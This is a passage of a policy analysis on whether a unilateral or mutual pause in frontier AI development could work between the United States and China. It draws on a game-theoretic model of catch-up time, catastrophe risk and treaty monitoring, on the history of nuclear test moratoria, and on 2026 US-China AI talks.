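Newer estimates are mostly at the lower end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are now mostly Chinese, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for leading Chinese open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months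 behind in April 2026. CAISI also claimed that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant.

Some of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag. The four-month lag equals eight points on Epoch's index. According to Epoch AI, the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The estimate also depends on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September as newer models appeared, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). These comparisons also cover only released models, and American companies have used stronger ones internally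 before releasing them. Four to eight months is a reasonable range for the lag, and the AI Futures Project also uses it.

The other important measurement is how quickly the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls. The threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite is an average over many models, and individual comparisons can show a larger drop. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 released three months later both score about 142 points. Epoch estimates that training took 3.3 × 10^25 operations for the Claude model and 4.0 × 10^24 for DeepSeek's, about an eighth as many. Two models from different companies cannot establish a rate of progress, and DeepSeek may have saved compute by learning from American models. But the comparison shows that a follower can sometimes match another developer's model with much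 less compute.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, even though it is only four to eight months behind. Chinese developers make much of their progress by distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States, and they would have less and less to copy if American companies stopped.

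Gan turns this argument into a formula. Suppose the gap in capability is *G*₀ when the leader stops. Each month the follower closes an amount *a* through its own research. It also closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's published, leaked or copied methods and models. The catch-up time T\*, the months the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped, follows in three steps:

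1. When the gap is *G*, it shrinks by *a* + *δG* a month.
2. After *t* months, the gap is therefore (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*.
3. Setting this to zero gives T\* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀/*a* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, its lag was the gap divided by its speed, *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀). If its own research closes one unit of the gap each month and diffusion initially closes another 3.9, a six-month lag is a gap of 29.4 units. The follower needs about 12 months to close that gap, rather than six, because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. Diffusion adds only 1.95 units a month once half the gap is gone, and almost nothing near the end.

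Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to find how much diffusion it would require. In his full model, where progress accelerates, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured the real share.

The evidence on diffusion is mixed. The American accusations of large-scale distillation, if true, would suggest a high share. But Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center think tank, plays down distillation in ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected* and credits much of Kimi K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. If the follower kept pace through its own research alone, its catch-up time in Gan's model would be only six months.

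Without diffusion, the simple formula gives a catch-up time equal to the measured lag of four to eight months. With as much diffusion as in the example, the catch-up time doubles to between eight and sixteen months. A government planning a lone freeze would need to know which estimate is closer to the truth, but present evidence is insufficient to determine this.

The answer also affects which protective measures help most. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security, adds about three months to the catch-up time. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, adds about a month and a half. Preventing theft and distillation would help much less if Chinese developers copied less than he assumes. The AI Futures Project suggests that a freeze could enlarge the American lead in the long run if companies used it to secure their models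 before building ones more worth stealing.

### What a year alone would achieve

Gan begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get through it and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project offered both figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain.

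In the model, danger comes both from using a capable system and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both. A year of this research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. A pause therefore helps only if researchers use it for safety research.

If both countries race, the chance that either causes a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and moves its capability researchers' chips to safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If both countries pause for those 12 months, it falls to 27%. A lone pause no longer than the catch-up time therefore reduces the risk nearly as much as a mutual pause of the same length.

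A mutual halt has a great advantage over a lone freeze because it can last longer. If both countries comply, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 7% after 24 months and to 2.3% after 36 months. A leader acting alone could not pause for that long without losing its lead.

The table gives the chance of catastrophe under two assumptions about how the danger ends. In the middle column, the danger ends for everyone when one country reaches the final level, perhaps because that country uses its AI to protect the world. In the right-hand column, the follower continues until it reaches the final level too.

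| Policy | Danger ends with first arrival | Both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and only serves customers | 71% | 96% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |
| Leader limits research to 5% of compute and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
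| Leader keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |

As the third row shows, if a law stopped training but let companies use all the freed chips to serve customers, the world would be only slightly safer than in a race. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal has that form, though the group regards it as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

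The low figure for a lone pause also depends on what happens afterwards. The follower draws level by the end of the 12 months, but the leader then pulls ahead again because Gan's follower, with nothing to copy, progresses at only 13% of the leader's full speed. The follower is this slow because Gan assumes a high share of diffusion. Against a rival with stronger research of its own, the United States might not recover its lead.

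If advanced AI took longer to arrive, it would be better to wait before using the lead to pause. When Gan doubles the 18 months to 36, the best time for a lone pause moves from the start of the period to almost 15 months in, and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. This partly supports Amodei's view that a country can waste its lead by stopping too early, although both versions begin with AI that can already automate machine-learning engineering.

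### How domestic rules can raise the risk

A government might prefer to slow its companies down without stopping them. The AI Futures Project proposes several ways to do this, and favours a monthly limit on the risk each company may create, as estimated by independent assessors. Another proposal would bar companies from using a model for AI research until some time, perhaps nine months, after it finished training.

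Gan finds that versions of both rules make the leader safer but the world more dangerous. For the leader alone, the ceiling reduces the chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule reduces it to 68%. With a follower racing, the global chance rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the older-model rule.

Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous. The follower has no such rule and reaches similar capabilities, so the world has two dangerous programmes for longer. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the older-model rule.

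A fixed limit on research compute spreads the delay over the whole period. If companies use 5% of their compute for capability research, 25% for safety and the remaining 70% to serve customers, the global risk is 41%. The AI Futures Project suggested almost the same split, as a simpler step to take before the risk ceiling.

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late because the risk is greatest then and AI can help most with safety research. It would set the ceiling so that the United States stayed ahead of China, and would relax it if China accelerated. Gan's ceiling does not adjust this way, so he has not tested the full proposal. But in his version the leader also stays ahead, and global risk still rises. A rule designed only to keep the lead could therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

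The same problem arises with very slow development. A leader that spends only about 0.85% of its compute on capability research can stay narrowly ahead to the end, because the follower eventually has little left to copy. But getting there takes nearly four years, and the follower's systems are dangerous for much of that time. Even if the leader spends a quarter of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe is 67%.

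### What holds a mutual halt together

For a mutual halt, Gan has to assume what governments want. In his example, survival is worth 1 to each government. Sole control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4, or 2 if the countries share control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances secretly and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. These figures give four payoffs:

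- Both countries pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 for each.
- One advances and the other does not respond: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 for the one that advances.
- Both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 for each.
- One waits while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the one that waits.

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers a mutual pause to a race but gains by advancing whatever its rival does, so without monitoring, both race. Gan acknowledges that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence.

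Monitoring can change whether a country cheats if cheating risks losing what the country hoped to gain. Gan calls a secret advance a breakout. The response window, *w*, is the time the complying country has to detect a breakout and respond before it becomes decisive. If inspectors discover breakouts at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance that they fail to discover one within the window is e^(−*mw*). If they discover it in time, the complying country restarts development and both countries return to the race, which is worth 1.0.

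A halt then has to pass two tests:

1. **Deterrence.** A cheat gets 1.0 if discovered and 2.2 more if not, while a complying country gets 1.5 more than the race would give it. Cheating does not pay if 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) is at most 1.5, so *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.
2. **Participation.** Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month.

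Both tests can succeed only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than the halt is worth to the two governments. Even with a longer one, both countries might race if each expected the other to.

A halt can pass both tests and still leave a great deal of danger. At the start, with a 12-month window, the least monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time. That is enough to deter because a government caught cheating would lose a lot, but one that tried anyway would have a 68% chance of success. By the same formula, cutting that chance of success to 10% would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Anyone who believes a single breakout could kill everyone would want much stronger verification than these governments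 would agree to fund.

### Why the halt weakens with time

Gan's main result is that the response window shrinks even when both countries comply. Neither improves its AI, so the visible gap stays the same. But companies keep installing chips to serve their customers, and in the model the total doubles every six months. The later a country cheated, the more chips it could use and the faster it would catch up.

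| Months into the halt | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Value of halt after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months, and the two governments would no longer agree to pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. By month 24, deterring one would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would expect from a race. On these assumptions, Plan A's five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring or other safeguards.

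The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If the cost doubles, the halt cannot begin. If it halves, the halt can last until at least month 31.8. The example stops applying at that point because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. A country that needs two months to restart after discovering a breakout also loses those months from its window, which moves the date earlier, to month 10.9.

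Gan also shows that the halt could last longer, until month 25.5, if both countries did the same amount of safety research and inspectors confirmed it. This would make the halt safer and therefore worth more to each government, so both would pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. Checking the safety research would add costs, but the halt would still last longer as long as the unit cost of monitoring rose by less than about a quarter.

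A halt is harder to sustain when the countries are more evenly matched. A follower that had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, more than either country would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible. Less diffusion also makes a halt harder to sustain, because a follower that kept pace mostly through its own research would not slow down much as it approached the leader's level. If diffusion supplied 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, the halt could last only until month 2.5.

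When countries are at exactly the same level, any breakout immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a six-month lead were decisive, no halt would be possible at the baseline cost. If a decisive lead had to be 12 months, the halt could last until month 12.4.

In Gan's baseline example, a lone freeze that lasts too long would rule out a mutual halt. The follower continues during the freeze, so the leader's 12-month catch-up time shrinks by one month each month. After about five months it would fall below 6.89 months, and a mutual halt would be too fragile for both governments to accept. A government that froze first in the hope of a treaty would therefore have about five months to get one, even though it could keep its lead for twelve. Gan does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his figures. Cheaper monitoring would give the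 government more time to reach a treaty.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption about a mutual halt is that a follower that cheats gains something lasting by overtaking the leader's frozen level. In the baseline example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes that level, but the leader restarts after the planned 36 months and still reaches the final level first, at month 39.6. If what matters is reaching the final level first, the follower's breakout is not decisive and its shrinking catch-up time is no reason for the halt to fail. Gan's clock applies if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's data centres.

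Gan assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, but more chips would help a cheating leader too. The result changes if the leader's breakout instead becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as it could have made in 12 months at full speed at the start. The follower's window to respond then shrinks faster than the leader's, and the halt can last only until month 12.4.

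The results for a lone freeze depend much more on the assumption that the first country to reach the final level ends the danger everywhere. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a 12-month lone pause is 94%, not much lower than the 99% for a race, because the follower still has to pass through the most dangerous stage. The chance would fall to 62% if the follower's own safety research were as productive as the leader's, and to 47% if the follower kept its weaker research but adopted half of the leader's progress in safety. Publishing safety research during a lone freeze could therefore matter more than the length of the freeze.

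The rule also matters for a mutual halt. Without it, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% after a 24-month halt, because the less careful country eventually resumes. A halt followed by an uncontrolled restart would postpone much of the danger, which is a reason to agree on restart terms in advance.

Gan's model has only two players, each treated as a single actor. If a developer elsewhere caught up within a couple of years, as Scher and colleagues guessed, two countries in a mutual halt might face a third competitor at about the time monitoring became too expensive.

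The 18.9 months depend on governments seeing a moderate danger. When Gan replaces the 10% and 40% in the governments' calculations with the chances from the rest of his model, 2.3% for a 36-month halt and 80% for a race, the race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a breakout succeed than restart its own development. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the halt can then last only until month 10.4. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but a halt is worth so little that it fails almost at once.

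Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and he counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets a country exposes to inspectors. Both omissions make a halt look easier than it would be. His governments also decide only once, so they do not consider the value of keeping the agreement going. That value would give them another reason not to cheat, so leaving it out makes a halt look harder.

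An agreement could change how fast the number of chips grows. Gan does not model an end to chip production, but his equations suggest that if the number of chips stopped growing when the halt began, a party that cheated late would have no more computing power than one that cheated early. The catch-up time would stay at 12 months or slightly more, and the monitoring that deterred a breakout on the first day would still deter one years later. An agreement that stopped chip production, as the hardwired pause would, could therefore last much longer than one that only stopped training.

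This inference holds only if research stops too. In the model, compute grows fourfold a year. If chip production ended but secret research kept making training three times more efficient each year, a cheater's effective computing power would grow almost as fast as before. If efficiency helps as much as extra chips, the last possible date would move only from month 18.9 to about month 24. In practice, efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a halt. Limiting both chips and research protects a halt much better than limiting either alone.

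### Whether winning is worth it

Gan's results come from a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government always wants to win if it can do so safely enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes two schools of thought on AI development. One, which goes back to Armstrong and colleagues, models it as a race to the bottom in which competition makes everyone less careful. The other, which the paper attributes to Katzke and Futerman and to Young, treats it as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather pause if its rival does and races only because it fears that the rival will not.

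*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also presents its own model, in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Because winning in this model can do a state more harm than good, self-interest no longer makes a race inevitable.

Changing one number at a time in Gan's formulas shows how much the results depend on this. The first row of the table is his example, and the other two are calculated from his formulas.

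| Assumption | Both pause | Advance while rival pauses | Both race | Wait while rival advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's example | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A secret advance has a 38% chance of catastrophe, not 20% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Control of advanced AI is worth nothing | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once a secret advance has a 34% chance of causing catastrophe, which makes it nearly as dangerous as an open race. Neither country then gains by cheating on a halt, but each would still race if it expected the other to. Inspectors would mainly serve to reassure each government, and preventing cheating would not require the threat of a response.

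If nobody can control advanced AI, winning the race is worth nothing, and a country does better by pausing whether or not its rival does. It would still prefer the rival to pause too, but it has no selfish reason to race. This is the strongest theoretical case for a national freeze, and it requires no treaty or inspectors. The argument fails if the government thinks it has a reasonable chance of controlling what it builds.

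Gan reports that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how much safety countries choose when they have different information about each other's capabilities, and how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk. Gan's own model assumes that countries know each other's capabilities exactly, so it cannot show what happens when a government overestimates its rival and races out of fear.

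*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a research race in which all competitors share the danger of a disaster. In this race, a company's internal progress becomes visible, and produces profits and risk, only after a delay. In Gan's model, such a delay would shorten the response window unless inspectors could see the internal work. Two months of invisibility would have the same effect as a two-month delay in restarting, and a halt could then last only until month 10.9. The assumption that risk arises only after deployment looks doubtful after the attack on Hugging Face.

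Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face. Trump's claim that whoever wins superintelligence wins fits the first row of the table, in which China would gain by continuing development while the United States froze its own. If Chinese leaders believed the second row instead, they would expect to do better by joining an American freeze than by racing on, provided they could verify that the freeze was real.

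## Whether one country's restraint leads a rival to follow

Chinese leaders might join an American freeze if they feared an AI disaster more than they wanted to win the AI race, but this is untested because no country has yet stopped AI development. The closest evidence comes from nuclear testing, which governments stopped several times without waiting for a treaty. Their rivals sometimes followed, but often late, and usually after finishing the tests they wanted.

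| First to stop | What others could detect | Who followed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, March 1958 | Fallout from tests in the air, and large underground explosions | Nobody at first; all three nuclear powers stopped that November | The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 |
| United States, June 1963 (tests in the atmosphere only) | Fallout | The Soviet Union and Britain, by treaty, within eight weeks | The treaty is still in force, but tests moved underground |
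| Soviet Union, August 1985 | Seismic signals, some of them recorded on Soviet soil from 1986 | Nobody | The Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 |
| Soviet Union, October 1991 | Seismic signals from all but very small tests | France and the United States in 1992, China in 1996 | A full test ban that countries signed in 1996 but is not in force |

### The first moratorium and the partial ban

In the 1950s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests was reaching people all over the world, and the public pressed the three nuclear powers to stop testing. The Soviet Union was the first to announce a halt, on 31 March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests. President Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as propaganda, and the United States and Britain went ahead with the tests they were about to begin. The Soviet Union resumed testing by the end of September.

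Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year once talks on a test ban began, provided that the Soviet Union stopped too. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hurried through their last tests in the autumn of 1958. From early November, none of them tested for almost three years, although they had signed no agreement to stop. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first.

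Aircraft could collect radioactive debris from a test in the air, which is how the United States had discovered the first Soviet bomb in 1949. Underground tests were harder to identify because the shaking can resemble that of a small earthquake. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and estimated that about 170 stations on land and ten ships could identify explosions down to about 5 kilotons (5,000 tons of TNT). Nobody built the network, and American scientists soon worked out that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large cavern. During the moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, also ran secret experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy. They did not count these as tests, and no foreign government could have detected them.

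France had not joined the moratorium, and it tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. Soviet officials complained that a NATO country was testing while its allies claimed to have stopped. The complaint was probably more an excuse than a reason, since by the summer of 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was confronting the West over Berlin and his weapon designers had new bombs to test. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. More than fifty tests followed in a little over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons.

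Soviet engineers must have begun preparing so many tests well before the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and American intelligence had not given a clear warning. The United States tested underground two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. President Kennedy said that March that his country would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium". An AI halt without inspectors has the same problem, because a government can comply for years while preparing to resume.

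Kennedy still tried limited restraint, promising on 10 June 1963 that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. British, American and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow in July, and their governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. Talks on a full ban had stalled because the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev would allow only two or three. The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, so the treaty banned only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's borders.

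The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed such steps a year earlier. He argued that a country could slow an arms race by announcing a small concession in advance, making it easy to check, and going further only if its rival responded. The 1963 pledge fits the theory well, but restraint was easy in this case. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months before, both countries had just completed long series of atmospheric tests, and both could go on testing underground. The United States carried out about 700 of its 1,054 tests after signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

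### Why the Freeze campaign wanted both sides to stop

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote the appeal that launched the Nuclear Freeze campaign. She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and new missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. The campaign insisted that the freeze be mutual and verifiable. Forsberg thought the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither country would fall behind if both stopped. If the campaign had asked Americans to stop alone, they would have had to trust Moscow, and churches, trade unions and moderate politicians would have been much slower to support it.

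Forsberg's supporters also argued that a complete freeze would be easier to check than a treaty with ceilings. Inspectors enforcing a ceiling have to count missiles and compare the total with the limit, whereas any new missile violates a freeze. Voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that voted on them in November 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a weakened version the following May. The Senate rejected it that October.

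President Reagan called the freeze "a very dangerous fraud". In his view, it would have preserved a Soviet advantage and given Moscow no reason to negotiate reductions, because the Soviet Union had already deployed new medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, while the American missiles meant to match them were not due until the end of 1983. Other critics pointed out that satellites could photograph missile silos but not warheads inside a factory. A full freeze would have needed inspectors in places that Soviet leaders had never opened. Supporters replied that each country could already destroy the other many times over, so small gaps hardly mattered.

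A mutual halt on AI development would preserve an American lead, so Chinese officials have more reason than American ones to raise Reagan's objection and call it a trap. The Sanders bills, in contrast, would have the United States stop alone, which Forsberg's campaign deliberately did not ask for.

### Gorbachev's lone moratorium

On 6 August 1985, forty years after the bombing of Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally suspended all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join. Reagan refused. His officials noted that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests, while the United States still wanted to develop new warheads, check old ones and do research for missile defence. They also doubted they could detect small Soviet tests.

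Gorbachev extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. The US House of Representatives voted in 1986 to restrict American testing, but the restriction never became law. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, about three weeks after the first American test of that year.

The moratorium did open Soviet territory to foreign scientists. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet site. They found the hard rock there carried signals so well that they could detect much smaller explosions than many officials in Washington had assumed. But when Soviet tests resumed,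 the scientists had to switch off their instruments during the explosions.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 the United States ratified two older treaties limiting the size of tests, with stronger verification. Gorbachev's unilateral moratorium on testing probably helped bring this about, although it did not stop any American tests. A country that froze AI development alone could similarly invite foreign scientists into its data centres, and might develop useful inspection methods even if no other country followed.

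### The stop that lasted

The next Soviet moratorium came as the country was breaking up. Protesters in Kazakhstan had already forced Soviet officials to cancel tests, and the Kazakh government closed the main test site in August 1991. Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin later extended it for Russia. France suspended its tests in April 1992. Members of the US Congress who had wanted a test ban for years could now cite the Russian and French moratoria, and in October President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a law that included a nine-month moratorium. The last American test had taken place on 23 September. Britain also had to stop because it tested in Nevada.

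This halt in nuclear testing is the best example of one country stopping alone and its main rival following, but the rivalry had almost ended by then. American laboratories had decades of test data and replaced testing with computer simulations and small experiments, so they lost much less by stopping than they would have in 1958.

China took longer to stop nuclear testing. It carried out seven tests between October 1993 and July 1996, mostly to develop smaller, more modern warheads. On the day of the last test, its 45th overall, it announced a moratorium starting the next day. France resumed testing in 1995 for a final series of six, then closed its test site. Both countries accepted a permanent ban once they had the data they wanted, which suggests that a country that is behind may keep going until it has what it needs.

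Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. It would ban all nuclear explosions and allow on-site inspections, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States and China signed but never ratified the treaty, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Even so, only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and the end of 2025.

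A rival can also copy a step away from restraint. Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to match the American position. In October 2025, Trump called for American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and within days Vladimir Putin told officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests. At a summit in China in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but reached no new arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

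Other countries may follow even when the main rivals do not. In April 2022 the United States promised not to test missiles that destroy satellites, because the debris endangers other objects in orbit. More than 35 countries later made the same promise, but most had never had such a missile. Russia and China, which had both tested them, did not join. Similarly, an American AI freeze would do little to slow China if the dozens of countries that copied it had no frontier developers.

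### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials often warn that AI could escape human control. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, warned in January 2025 against "reckless competition" between countries, and in 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". These statements come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which collects evidence that China is willing to cooperate. None of the officials it quotes proposed a halt, although MIRI campaigns for one and had every reason to include an official who did.

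The ambassador's "stop button" comes closest of these to supporting a halt, but a country can want to be able to shut down a dangerous system without wanting to slow the development of new ones. Some Chinese scientists go further. Yi Zeng, a leader of China's AI safety institute, signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. His signature shows that some people who may advise the government support the idea, but not that the government does.

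Chinese officials usually mention safety together with growth. In remarks from August 2026 published by Fudan University, the foreign ministry's AI coordinator compared development and security to the two wings of a bird and said China planned to enter a new stage of an "intelligent economy" by 2035. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in September that countries should "attach equal importance to development and security", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A government with such economic plans would give up a great deal by stopping AI development.

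China also suspects American motives. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that Fu accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" at the same meeting. The data-centre bill would probably deepen that suspicion, because it combines an American freeze with a near-total ban on exporting AI hardware. Chinese officials could easily take such a freeze for another attempt to hold China back.

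China made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons in 1963, when its government called the Partial Test Ban Treaty a fraud that protected the monopoly of the existing nuclear powers. It signed a full test ban 33 years later, after building and testing its own arsenal. China's present complaints therefore do not rule out an agreement on AI, but this precedent suggests that one may not come soon.

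### What the two governments have agreed

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first talks took place just before Xi came to Washington in September.

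The September summit produced the clearest commitments so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The two governments established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, promised another exchange by November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither quoted passage limits AI development. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

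US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. He expected the summit in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended a similar approach, a modest technical exchange without negotiations and with export controls off the agenda. It also recommended that senior officials bring technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled.

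Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's official account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day but gave no details. It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange that both governments had promised for November.

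The most specific result of the talks is an understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, which Bessent described to CNBC, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The understanding would extend a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The understanding, as Bessent described it, does not define those limits.

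These talks could still help with a later halt. Officials who already exchange testing methods and incident reports would know whom to call about a suspicious data centre, and might learn how far to trust each other. But neither government is trying to slow down. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September that AI's rapid advance "is not a reason to pause its further development", dpa-AFX reports. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said after Shenzhen that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

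### Where the comparison with nuclear testing fails

Nuclear tests are easier to detect from a distance than AI development. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network was only partly complete in 2006, but it still detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. A training run produces no such signal. Satellite images can show a data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers. Chinese officials would therefore find it much harder to confirm an American AI freeze than Americans found it to confirm Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests, and the United States would have the same difficulty if China claimed to have followed.

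Stopping nuclear tests also left both countries well protected. The Soviet Union had nearly 40,000 warheads when Gorbachev stopped testing, so it could still deter an attack while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. An AI freeze would leave existing models in use, but they may not protect a country from a rival that goes on to build superintelligence. If more capable AI brings only gradual advantages, the comparison is closer, and a year of lone restraint might weaken a country no more than Gorbachev's moratorium weakened the Soviet Union.

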